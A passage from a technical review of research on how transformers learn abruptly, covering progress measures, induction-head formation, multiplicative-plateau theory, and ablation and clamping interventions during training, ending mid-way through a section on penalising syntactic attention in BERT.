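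Billa also tried to test causation by freezing one of the smallest model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to 11,500. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. In the main experiment, the same model learned three-digit addition at step 7,500 without freezing, so ordinary variation between runs is nearly as large as the effect. Billa therefore does not treat this experiment as reliable causal evidence.

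### The late-emerging task in Pythia-2.8B

The most ambitious result concerns the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Billa found no precursor on seven standard test sets, so he screened seven more and chose an ordering puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard that the model learned late. RankMe on the puzzle's prompts was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps.

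The low point at step 32 would come before anything the model learned later, and Billa chose this puzzle because the model learned it late. The 49,000 figure matches the number of steps from the recovery at step 1,000 to the 24% score at step 50,000. Under the 50% rule that Billa uses for the small models, the lead would be at least 90,000 steps longer. Training ended at step 143,000, so the model never held a 50% score for three checkpoints.

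The smaller Pythia-410M is a better test because it shows the same collapse and recovery without the lasting skill that should follow. It reached 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%. The signal therefore preceded lasting improvement in only one of these two models.

Sampling error is harder to judge because Billa doesn't report how many ordering puzzles the test contained. The reported scores are all possible with a set of 50, which would give a margin of about 14 percentage points either way at a score of 50%. Another of Billa's test sets, made up of syllogisms, has 26 questions, and at that size the margin would be about 19 points. The rise from 0% is probably real at either size, but it may partly reflect learning to answer in the required format, since the puzzles are multiple choice and even random guessing among the options would score well above zero.

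### Tasks where structure and performance change together

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used an artificial grammar in which one can calculate what the loss should be at each stage. Each sentence starts as a single hidden symbol. Each symbol splits into two or three others, and after three rounds of splitting, the resulting symbols are the words. The model has to predict the last word from all the others, with no information about the hidden symbols.

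This is difficult because the same words can be grouped in different ways. The last three words might come from one symbol that split in three, or the last two might come from a symbol that split in two, with an unrelated word before them. The ideal method, the inside-outside algorithm, works up from the words to the hidden symbols, then back down to the missing word.

Each plateau in the loss corresponds to something specific the model has learned. With eight symbols per level and a quarter of possible combinations allowed, guessing uniformly gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. A model that has learned which words occur together but can't distinguish the groupings should reach about 1.21, by Parley's approximate formula. One that can identify three-way groups should reach about 0.69, and further plateaus follow as the model uses the deeper rules. The measured loss levels off near the predicted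 values.

Parley then probed for three hidden symbols, and each became readable at the stage where the model needs it. This is strong evidence that the stages reflect grammatical knowledge, since Parley derived both the loss values and the relevant symbols from the grammar. Structure and loss coincide in these results, but the results come from only one checkpoint per stage (steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152), so a symbol could become readable many thousands of steps before the loss fell. Parley adds that the choice of checkpoint within a stage makes no qualitative difference. This counts somewhat against a long lead, because if a symbol became readable halfway through a plateau, late checkpoints on that plateau would look different from early ones.

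**Counting characters.** To break lines of text at a fixed width, a model must track how many characters the current line contains. Chaudhari (2026), in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer on this task and found that its activations lie along a curve ordered by character count. The curve forms as the model begins to predict line breaks accurately. Starting from smaller initial weights delays the transition.

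Chaudhari also ablated the character-count directions at different points in training, which Naidu and colleagues did not do for their features. Ablation has no effect early on, but it raises the loss more and more as the curve approaches its final shape. Here the model comes to depend on the structure gradually as it forms, with no sign that a finished counter exists before the model uses it.

A linear probe might date this structure too early. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, also represents character counts along curves. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a helix-like shape in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. As the count increases, the representation rotates in two directions and rises almost steadily along a third. A linear probe could read the count from the third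 direction alone, before the rotating part had formed.

Internal structure can also appear after training performance improves, but at the same time as test performance improves. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), a one-layer transformer learns to compare items in a ranked list. Its accuracy on the training comparisons peaks almost at once. The network's internal representations of the items line up in order only later, as accuracy improves on comparisons unlike those in training. With further training, both this ordering and accuracy on the unfamiliar comparisons get worse.

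### Is a readable feature one the model is building towards?

The carry probe shows how easily a readable feature can be mistaken for a computed one. The model sees the correct earlier digits while it trains, so at position i the digits xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are all available in its input. The carry is 1 exactly when

xᵢ + yᵢ − zᵢ ≥ 1

In the worked example, the left-hand side is 2, 1, 1 and −1, which gives the correct carries 1, 1, 1 and 0. This rule is linear, so a linear probe can apply it. If attention has only copied the two input digits to the right place, the probe can calculate the carry even though the network has not. Comparing with random weights does not rule this out, because the network learns the copying. Finding the carry before the loss falls is therefore good evidence that the network has begun to line up its inputs, but weaker evidence that it has begun to add.

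Copying the right digits could still be a step towards addition. To find out why such features develop, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divided the training signal for a feature at one position into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token at that position. The pre-caching part comes from predictions at later positions, which can use the feature through attention. The circuit-sharing part arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can also appear at others where it has no use.

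The researchers tested this with sequences whose first half is random and whose second half repeats the token that most often followed "A" in the first. Knowing that the previous token was "A" can't help the model predict the random half, but the model needs that information to predict the second half. When the researchers stopped later losses from influencing earlier positions, the models could no longer learn the task. Whether the previous token was "A" was hardest to read from models that had this restriction and also used separate weights for the two halves.

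Researchers estimated how much each part of the training signal moved a feature towards its final form in a model trained on the board game Othello. For squares that don't affect the next legal move, the 95% interval for the direct part includes zero (−4.69 to 2.74). The effect of pre-caching is positive but small (0.55 to 3.05), and the effect of circuit sharing is larger (2.93 to 9.91). Much of what a probe can read about those squares exists because the same weights are useful elsewhere.

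The same explanation could apply to the largest-sum task. Naidu and colleagues probed the input tokens for the sign of the previous number. They excluded those tokens from the loss, so the sign has no direct training signal there. Either later positions use it or it is a by-product of shared weights, and the probe result would be the same in both cases.

The comparison across budgets doesn't establish whether the drop reliably follows once the quiet features are readable. Each point is a completed run, and the runs just below the threshold ended with readable quiet features but with the loss still on the plateau. More training might have brought the drop, so these runs are not clear failures, but a readable carry did not mean that the drop was close enough for the run to reach it. Estimating how often the signal is a false alarm would require training many such runs for longer and counting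 those that never improve.

Removing the feature during the plateau would also fail to show whether it is a by-product or a vital part of a mechanism still missing its other parts. The model still performs near chance at that stage, so ablation would barely change its loss in either case. Chaudhari's early ablations, which had no effect, are therefore ambiguous. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires a training-time intervention.

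## Theory: how gradual internal change produces an abrupt drop

A network's loss can stay flat and then drop abruptly even when nothing inside the network changes suddenly. This can happen when good performance depends on several parts at once, because improving one part helps little while the others are still poor. For example, an induction circuit must look back one token, match and copy, and none of these helps with induction unless all three work. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) represents such a circuit by three vectors that the model must learn together, extending an earlier toy model with two.

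### Three parts multiplied together

The simplest version replaces each vector with a single number. The model multiplies three numbers, a, b and c, and their product should be 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Under gradient descent in continuous time, each number moves in the direction that lowers the loss, at a speed equal to the slope. For a, this gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

The factor bc causes the plateau. If b and c are both 0.1, a learns at only a hundredth of the speed it would have if they were both 1 and the error were the same. If all three numbers start at 0.1, they stay equal, and the equation becomes

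da/dt = a²(1 − a³)

The time a takes to go from one value to another is the integral of 1/[a²(1 − a³)] between those values. The integrand equals 1/a² + a/(1 − a³). Between a = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the first term contributes 10 − 2 = 8 time units and the second contributes 0.13.

| Time | Each part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.50 | 0.383 |
| 8.9 | 0.70 | 0.216 |
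| 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.037 |

The parts take 8.1 units to reach 0.5, while the loss falls only from about 0.50 to 0.38. They reach 0.9 about 1.4 units later, when the loss is near 0.04. The same equation holds throughout, and the parts grow faster over time because each one speeds up the others.

Fixing b and c at 1 removes the plateau. Then da/dt = 1 − a, so a starts growing at 0.9 per unit of time instead of 0.01. The loss is 0.405·e^(−2t), which falls fastest at the start and reaches 0.04 after about 1.2 units of time. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern with vectors. Fixing one vector at its target sped up learning but left an abrupt drop, while fixing two produced a smooth exponential curve.

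The plateau gets longer with more parts and with smaller starting values. The next table gives the time equal parts take to reach 0.5.

| Parts to learn | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 4,998 |

Singh and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss where every part is zero. The slope there is zero in every direction, but the point is a saddle rather than a minimum, because the loss falls if all the parts move towards their targets and rises if one of them moves the opposite way. With two parts, a small step of size ε changes the loss by about ε². With three, it changes by about ε³, so the slope near this point is even smaller.

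### Why every part appears to lead the loss

Suppose a researcher measures a during this run and dates both curves by the rules described earlier.

| Share of the total change | Part a | Loss | Apparent lead of the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75 | 7.39 | 2.64 |
| 50% | 8.34 | 8.74 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 9.58 | 9.45 | −0.13 |

Under the first two rules, a leads the loss, and b and c lead it by exactly the same amounts, although none of the three comes before the others. Under the last rule, the loss leads. Neither a nor the loss is really delayed, since the loss at any moment is ½(1 − a³)² for the value of a at that moment. The apparent lead comes from the shape of this function, which is nearly flat when a is small. A lead therefore doesn't show that one structure triggered the drop.

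A consistent order among the parts also doesn't show that the leading part triggers the drop. Under these equations, a² − b² never changes. If a starts at 0.3 and the others at 0.1, a stays ahead throughout and passes 0.5 when b and c are only at 0.41. It leads because it started higher, and its growth still depends on b and c. Holding a at zero would keep the loss at 0.5 forever, but so would holding b or c at zero. Such an experiment would show that a is necessary for the drop, but not that it is the trigger.

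Measurements from an ordinary run also can't show how quickly a part would form by itself. Researchers often call these structural measures progress measures. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) used them to follow induction heads as they formed in a small network. Singh and colleagues describe them as correlational, and tested two in the three-vector model: the squared cosine between a and its target, and the loss that a checkpoint would have if b and c were replaced by their targets. Both changed abruptly, even though a learns smoothly when b and c are held at their targets throughout training.

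The single-number version shows why. Replacing b and c with 1 at each checkpoint gives a loss of ½(1 − a)², which is 0.41 at the start, 0.32 after 5 units and 0.13 after 8.1. This changes how the checkpoint performs, but a was still trained with the original b and c, which slowed its learning. Measuring how fast a can form alone requires fixing b and c at 1 during training. Singh and colleagues did the equivalent in a transformer by clamping activations.

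### An induction head described by three numbers

The product model assumes that a circuit has a few parts that multiply together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar description from a simplified transformer. The transformer receives N items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again. It must output that item's label, so after "A 3 B 7 A" the answer is 3.

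The items and labels are random vectors with D coordinates. Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same position vector with the two halves swapped, so the first layer can learn which item belongs to each label. The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends what it retrieves to the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps different pieces of information separate.

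This model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 if D is 32. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move them in only 19 independent ways, whatever D is. The proof requires that all weights start at zero, every update uses the average gradient over all possible data, and rotating the vectors doesn't change the data's distribution.

Most of the reduction in parameters comes from the last condition, that rotated data are just as likely as the original data. The average gradient then can't favour any direction, so a block of weights that compares items with items must be a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. A block that compares positions can also contain a multiple of the swap. Weights that start at zero already have this form, and every update preserves it. Only 19 numbers remain, which Muşat and colleagues call pseudo-parameters: 3 in the first layer, 12 in the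 second and 4 in the output layer.

Three of the 19 parameters dominate after training, and together they make an induction head. The first, α, controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, as a previous-token head does. The second, β, controls how strongly a repeated item attends to the label that now contains information about the same item. The third, γ, controls how strongly the model outputs that label.

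When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and kept the other 16 at zero, the loss followed a very similar curve and the head formed slightly earlier, so the other 16 are unnecessary for this task. Reddy had earlier proposed a model with three corresponding parameters, but wrote them directly into the attention scores. Muşat and colleagues show how gradient descent on the weights can produce them.

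### When the three numbers grow

To calculate how long the head takes to form, Muşat and colleagues add further assumptions. Only α, β and γ can change, and they change continuously. All the item, label and position vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The repeated item always belongs to the last pair, and no position can attend to itself. The loss then has an exact formula:

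L = γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1

where s = exp[β·e^α/(e^α + 2N − 2)]. The quantity s measures how much more attention the correct label gets than any other position. It is 1 before training.

They count a parameter as having emerged when it first passes ½. For large N, the parameters emerge in a fixed order.

γ emerges first, after a time proportional to N. Before the attention layers learn anything, they return the average of all the items and labels. This average contains a little of the correct label, so outputting it is slightly better than outputting nothing.

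**The model learns β next**, after a time proportional to N². Once the model outputs what it retrieves, retrieving the right label lowers the loss. Even an untrained first layer gives each label a weak signal from the item before it, and the second layer can start matching on that signal. The signal weakens as N grows, which makes this stage slow.

**α emerges last**, also after a time proportional to N². Its gradient contains both β and γ as factors, so α barely grows until both of them have grown.

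The total time is therefore proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to emerge. Muşat and colleagues measured the times for several values of N and found the predicted pattern, although they lowered the threshold for α and β to 0.1 to separate them more clearly. They suggest that text in which the same words recur close together might speed up emergence by effectively shortening the context.

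For N = 16, the formula implies that the loss has fallen by at most 3.5% when the last parameter passes ½. The whole sequence therefore takes place on the plateau, and these times do not show when the loss transition happens.

The order also depends on the threshold. Dividing the equation for α's growth by the one for β's and integrating gives

e^α − 1 + (2N − 2)α = (N − 1)β²

For N = 16, β is about 1.0 when α reaches 0.5, but only 2.7 when α reaches 3. The two values cross near 2.25, while the loss is still at least 91% of its starting value. The matching step therefore comes before the previous-token step if the threshold is ½, and after it if the threshold is 3.

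In this model, γ can start alone, β needs γ, and α needs both, whereas in the product model every part needs both of the others. An early part can thus get ahead of the later ones and help them grow, but the loss curve alone would not distinguish this from three parts growing together.

### A simpler solution that holds training back

In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the crude solution of outputting the average label is a useful step, because β has no gradient until γ has grown. In other cases, a crude solution might draw the network away from the better one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, which studies transformers that learn Markov chains, random sequences in which each token's probability depends only on the token before it.

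Every training sequence has its own randomly chosen transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. The crude method counts how often each token has appeared. The better one counts what has followed the current token, which is a statistical form of induction. With k possible tokens, if token i has occurred n times with a successor and j has followed it m times, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

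(m + 1)/(n + k)

In "A B A B A B A", for example, B has followed A three times out of three, so the better method gives B a 4/5 probability of coming next, while simple counting gives it 3/7.

Two-layer transformers learned these methods in stages. The loss fell quickly to the level that counting single tokens can achieve, stayed near it for a long time, then dropped close to the best possible level. The model's predictions were close to the counting method's during the plateau and diverged from them during the second drop. The same stages appeared with ten random seeds, though the exact timing varied. One-layer transformers stayed at the counting level even with eight times as much training.

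Edelman and colleagues tested whether the crude method of counting tokens was slowing the model down. They changed the training data so that both tokens of a two-token chain were about equally common, which made counting them useless. Models trained on these data learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

The change in the data removed the reward for counting, but it also made neighbouring tokens more informative about each other, which could also speed up learning. In a two-token chain, the correlation between neighbouring tokens is p + q − 1, where p and q are the probabilities that each token repeats. In the original data, p and q vary independently between 0 and 1, so the average squared correlation is 1/6. If q must equal p, as in the idealised version of the new data, the average is 1/3. Edelman and colleagues write only that the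 simpler solution "may delay" the better one.

Their theory shows how such a delay could arise. They reduce the transformer to a vector v, which controls how far back the first layer attends, and a matrix W, which controls which tokens the second layer treats as matching. The output depends on the product of v and W, so this is a product model, but one in which a different setting of v and W gives the crude solution. For the better solution, v must make the first layer attend one token back, and W must make the second layer match identical tokens. For the crude solution, counting, v must make the first layer attend to the current token, and W must make the second layer treat all tokens alike.

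If both parts start out uniform, the first update already moves W towards matching identical tokens. The weights on its diagonal grow about four times as much as the rest. The same update moves v most strongly towards the current token, when it should move towards the previous one. The change in W starts pushing v towards the previous token only at the second update. If W learns slowly, v can stay near the counting solution for a long time. When the two tokens are equally common, the strong push towards the current token disappears.

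But when Edelman and colleagues trained this reduced model, it spent little or no time at the counting solution, even though it could represent that solution. So whether a simple solution causes a plateau depends on how quickly the parts learn. Edelman and colleagues also prove that two updates are enough to reach the better solution, but their proof uses specially chosen data for the second update, so it doesn't describe ordinary training.

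### What would tell the accounts apart

Both accounts predict hidden growth on the plateau followed by a sudden fall in the loss. The recorded plateau would look much the same whether each part needed the others in order to grow or the crude solution was pulling one of them away, so measuring the timing of an ordinary run more precisely can't distinguish the two accounts.

A better test would remove the reward for the crude solution without making the good one easier to learn. For the two-token chains, one could draw r, the correlation between neighbours, from its original distribution and give both tokens the same probability of repeating, (1 + r)/2. Counting would then be useless, but neighbouring tokens would be as strongly correlated as before. If the plateau disappeared, that would be strong evidence that counting had delayed the good solution. If the plateau stayed just as long, the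 dependence between the parts would be the better explanation.

Removing a crude solution could even lengthen a plateau. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, suppose the labels in each sequence added up to zero. The average label would then carry no information about the answer, so γ would have no gradient at the start and could not help the model learn β. If crude solutions act mainly as distractions, the same change should instead speed up learning.

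Supplying the missing parts during training should shorten the plateau if the parts depend on one another, even when the crude solution is still rewarded. But it would probably also shorten the plateau if the crude solution were causing the delay, because a nearly complete circuit gives the last part a strong gradient away from the crude solution. This experiment can therefore show that the parts depend on one another, but it can't rule out that the crude solution also prolongs the plateau. Since both causes can operate in the same network, as they do in the theory of Edelman and colleagues, it would be useful to measure how much each intervention shortens the plateau.

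### What the toy models leave out

In a language model, parts of a circuit can have other uses, and a part that is useful on its own can form before the rest. In the theory of Muşat and colleagues, α emerges last, but Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token heads form before induction heads. Those heads already help predict ordinary text, whereas α does not reduce the loss by itself in the item-label task. The theory fits somewhat better with the early links between layers that Hoogland and colleagues found.

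The optimiser also affects how long the plateau lasts. The product model uses plain gradient descent, while Singh et al. and Edelman et al. trained their transformers with Adam or a variant of it. Adam enlarges the updates of weights whose gradients are consistently small. If it made every part grow at a constant speed, the parts would reach 0.5 halfway through their rise from 0.1 to 0.9, instead of 85% of the way through. The loss would still be 0.38 then, so the curve would keep its shape but have a much shorter plateau. However, the random choice of training examples makes gradients noisy, and Adam can't fully compensate for a signal that is weak relative to that noise. The times in the tables above therefore can't be converted into training steps for a real model.

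The data are also simpler. Edelman and colleagues could generate as many new sequences as they needed. With a limited set, a model could also lower its training loss by memorising the sequences, and none of these equations account for that. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues did not test how well the model performs when the distribution of transition probabilities changes.

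Finally, the toy models have one copy of each part and a loss that depends on a single skill. A language model has many heads that can share a function or take it over from one another, as Xu found with induction heads. If several incomplete circuits grow at different speeds, the first to work reduces the error that the others could correct, which weakens their gradients. An average loss can also hide separate transitions, so a smooth curve is compatible with the product model if the network is learning many such products at once.

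## Interventions on the structure itself during training

Most causal evidence about attention heads comes from ablating them in saved checkpoints at test time. Experiments that change a head while the model is still learning can lead to a different conclusion about it.

### What removing a head leaves open

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models. At each checkpoint, they zeroed one head's contribution to the residual stream and measured the loss again. In models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the window in which those heads formed until the end of training. Removing an induction head also partly reversed the change in the model's predictions during that window. They conclude that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in these models, but call the evidence for small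 models with MLPs only suggestive. They did not ablate heads in their large models.

Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, but this score is a difference between two losses, so it can rise while the model gets worse. If an ablation raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.3 and the loss at token 500 from 2.6 to 2.8, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so when its general knowledge is damaged, the context can improve its predictions more.

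The result also depends on how a head is removed. Singh and colleagues' main results use a pattern-preserving ablation, which deletes what a head adds to later outputs but keeps the attention patterns of later heads as they were. This hides the effect of a previous-token head, whose role in induction is to shape a later head's attention. When they removed three previous-token heads from a two-layer transformer, accuracy was still 99.85% if they preserved the second layer's attention patterns, but fell to 69.87% if they let those patterns change and preserved the value vectors instead.

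Their model also shows how redundant heads can mask one another. It has eight heads per layer and no MLPs, and it learned a small matching task. Each sequence contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model must give that character's label. Labels are random in every sequence, so the model has to read them from the context.

Removing any single second-layer head from the trained model made almost no difference, except that removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by a percentage point or two. The strongest head alone reached 98%, and the other seven together did about as well. The strongest head and the other seven could each make up for the loss of the other, so the small effect of removing one head doesn't show that no head matters much.

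Singh and colleagues then trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head switched on, repeating this for each of the eight heads. The network learned the task every time, though the loss transition came later than with all eight heads on. The strongest head in the finished model was therefore not necessary for learning, and the extra heads mainly made learning faster.

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Chen and colleagues point out that a component left over from earlier in training can stay entangled with the rest of the network, so removing it does damage even though it is no longer useful. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that an induction circuit of three to six heads is "causally necessary" in every model tested. That claim is therefore about how trained models work, not how they learned.

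Researchers can also add a structure at test time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first Pythia checkpoint that completed a given prompt correctly and the checkpoint just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint with the later one's attention patterns in up to 16 heads, and this recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could evidently have completed the prompt if it had attended to the right places. But they picked the heads by their effect on that same prompt, and in a copying task, an attention pattern focused on the token to copy already supplies much of the answer. The experiment also doesn't explain why the patterns formed between the two checkpoints.

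Interventions during training can support stronger claims. If blocking a structure throughout training prevents the loss transition, the structure is necessary for it. If supplying the structure makes a model learn something it otherwise never learns, or removes the plateau, the structure is sufficient, given what the rest of the model can learn by itself. If the transition still happens but at a different step, the experiment shows only an effect on timing.

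### Smeared keys

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't easily do induction because the key at B contains no information about the A before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by changing the architecture. In their smeared-key models, each head mixes the key at every position j with the key at the position before:

new kⱼ = σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁

The model learns one number α per head, which the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) = 1, the head is ordinary, and when σ(α) = 0, each position uses the previous position's key. In the sequence A B … A, the second setting gives B the key of A, so the query at the second A can match it, and the head can attend to B and copy it. The model no longer needs a previous-token head, but it still has to learn to match and copy.

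One-layer models with smeared keys acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop. In two-layer models, it developed earlier than usual, and the induction heads and the bump in the loss moved with it. (The paper's main text extends this result to "two-layer and larger" models, but its description of the models lists only one-layer and two-layer versions with smeared keys.)

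The main rival explanation of the bump is that many mechanisms combining heads from different layers appear at once. Such mechanisms can't explain the one-layer model's improvement, because it has no heads in different layers to combine. Easy access to the previous token's key is enough for a large gain in in-context learning.

The experiment is less decisive for deeper models. Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several causes, part of the improvement would move earlier and the rest would stay at the usual time. But smeared keys could also speed up the other causes. For example, they help a head that detects "York" after "New", although it isn't doing induction. The two-layer result therefore shows an effect on when the improvement happens, but not how much of it comes from induction. It also doesn't show that induction is necessary, because the researchers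 made induction easier and never blocked it in a model that could otherwise have learned it.

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later turned the idea into a practical architecture. It treats keys and values separately so that a single layer can do induction, and reports that models learn induction heads faster this way.

### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Smeared keys supply one part of the circuit. Singh and colleagues supplied different parts in turn, by a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrite chosen activations with the values that a perfect circuit would produce, and gradient descent trains whatever remains. They divide the circuit into five computations:

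1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the key for the same character.
5. It copies the attended label to the output.

Based on its experiments, the paper groups these steps into three subcircuits. Subcircuit A is everything the first layer does (steps 1 and 2). Subcircuit B does the matching, including reading queries and keys (part of step 3, and step 4). Subcircuit C does the copying, including reading values (the rest of step 3, and step 5).

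Without clamping, accuracy stays near 50% for a long time. The model has learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence, but it chooses between them at about chance. The table shows how the loss curve changes when only one second-layer head is available and the researchers supply parts of its circuit.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B and C | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
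| Step 1 only | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| A | B and C | Plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| C | A and B | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| A and C | B | Close to a smooth exponential |
| A and B | C | Smooth exponential |

The transition stops being abrupt only when a single subcircuit is left to learn, as the product model predicts. Copying mattered more than earlier researchers had assumed. They had mostly treated it as easy and concentrated on matching.

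The second row gives reason for caution about structural measures that change before the loss does. Attention to the previous token is a common measure of progress towards induction, and in the language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed, it rose well before induction heads appeared. Yet supplying a perfect previous-token pattern from the first step barely changed when the loss fell, so in this task at least, learning that pattern is not what delays the drop. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token made learning much slower, probably because some of them normally help with copying.

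Clamping one part of a network also changes what the rest has to learn. To supply subcircuit A, Singh and colleagues run the network twice, once with each token replaced by its predecessor to get the attention patterns, and once with the original tokens to get the values. They acknowledge that this makes the second layer's task easier, since it never has to separate the two kinds of information. To supply copying, they convert the head's attention to the two labels directly into the output and rule out all other labels. That model starts at the 50% level, so its loss curve omits whatever an ordinary model learns to get there.

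The researchers clamped activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. When they froze the first layer at its final weights from an earlier run, the second layer learned much faster if the two runs started from the same random initialisation than if they didn't. Two networks can store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so a trained layer may be of little use to a new network that reads from other directions.

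They also supplied imperfect attention patterns. A pattern with all its weight on the correct label gave the smooth curve, and the curve became slower and then abrupt again as they moved the weight towards an even split. When they put all the weight on the *wrong* label, the smooth curve came back, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one, which leaves the correct one when there are only two. In this setting, an informative attention pattern is enough to remove the plateau, even if it isn't the induction pattern.

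The same method helps explain why some data delay the transition. With more classes of character, the full model's loss falls later, and matching alone takes longer to learn, but copying does not. More possible labels also delay the full model, but by slowing copying, with no effect on matching. Both changes slow learning when the researchers supply only subcircuit A, so they couldn't have identified which part was responsible from that experiment. The main clamping results held across five initialisations. The effect of labels was less consistent, since models sometimes learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

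Singh and colleagues also ran a test-time version of the experiment. They took checkpoints from an ordinary run and replaced the second-layer attention pattern with a perfect one, without further training. In this test, copying appeared to form abruptly, whereas it formed smoothly when they supplied the same pattern during training. In the ordinary run, copying was delayed until the other parts formed, because the model gets little training signal for copying a label it can't pick out.

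### Changing attention in the moving-window-sum task

Gopalani and Hu asked whether attention in particular holds a model back. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, then writes 16 outputs:

y₁ = x₁, and yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17 for the rest

If the inputs begin 5, 14, 9, the outputs begin 5, 2, 6. The transformer has one layer and one head, and it uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so weights can be negative and needn't add up to one. Each output after the first depends on exactly two inputs, so the researchers know where the head should attend. Their attention progress measure is the share of attention, ignoring signs, that falls on the right positions:

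progress = Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over the right pairs / Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs

This measure rises from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, it rises noticeably while the loss barely falls. During the plateau, the model gets the first output right and tends to repeat the same token for the others. Its internal vectors at different output positions are almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

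One experiment tested whether attention sets the length of the plateau by multiplying the attention at the right positions by a constant c. With c = 10 from the start, the model learned faster and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Starting at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. With c = 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer.

These are large changes. When the model predicts the ninth output, it can attend to 25 tokens, two of which are relevant. If it weights all 25 equally, the relevant two receive 8% of the attention. Multiplying their weights by 10 raises that to 47%, and multiplying by 0.2 lowers it to 1.7%. The factor also scales the gradient that trains those weights, so it changes how fast the head learns as well as where it attends. The models with reduced attention still solved the task eventually, perhaps by learning larger weights to compensate. The experiments show that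 scaling these weights affects when the model learns the task, but they don't test whether it needs this attention to learn it.

Gopalani and Hu also trained the model with some components taken from a finished run and the rest starting from random weights. Using the trained attention layer was enough to remove any significant plateau, and the model learned much faster. The plateau remained when they used the trained MLP, or the trained embeddings and output layer.

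The results are weaker evidence that the MLP is easy to learn. The runs with ready-made attention also kept the trained embeddings and normalisation, without which the attention pattern would be wrong, so the new MLP received useful inputs from the start. The ready-made MLP received inputs from new embeddings and a new attention layer. The mismatch that Singh and colleagues found between layers from different initialisations may also have slowed learning in those runs. Attention is itself a product of parts, because each attention weight depends on a query matrix multiplied by a key matrix. For these reasons, a plateau can remain when the MLP is ready-made, even if the MLP normally takes time to learn too.

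Baherwani and colleagues repeated the attention experiment on another task, using ordinary softmax attention. Their model reads 16 random bits and produces 16 more. Each output bit indicates whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. The positions of those three bits differ between outputs but stay fixed throughout a run. Normally the loss falls in abrupt steps, each corresponding to the model learning the right inputs for one output. When the researchers added a bias towards the right inputs before the softmax, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a second task with states of 512 cells, models with the bias learned immediately, while models without it made no progress.

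There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and the bias gives the model the right choice for every output. The result shows that finding the relevant inputs is the hard part of the task and that combining them is easy. But any intervention that supplied the same information might shorten the plateau just as much. The result is also specific to tasks in which the relevant positions are fixed or nearly so. In ordinary text they change with every sentence, so no one can write down the right pattern in advance.

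### Penalising syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues came closest to doing so for text, with the help of an automatic parser. They added a term to BERT's loss that depends on how much attention passes between grammatically linked words:

L = L_MLM + λ · Σ γ(i, j), summed over all linked pairs of words

γ(i, j) = (largest αᵢⱼ in any head) + (largest αⱼᵢ in any head)

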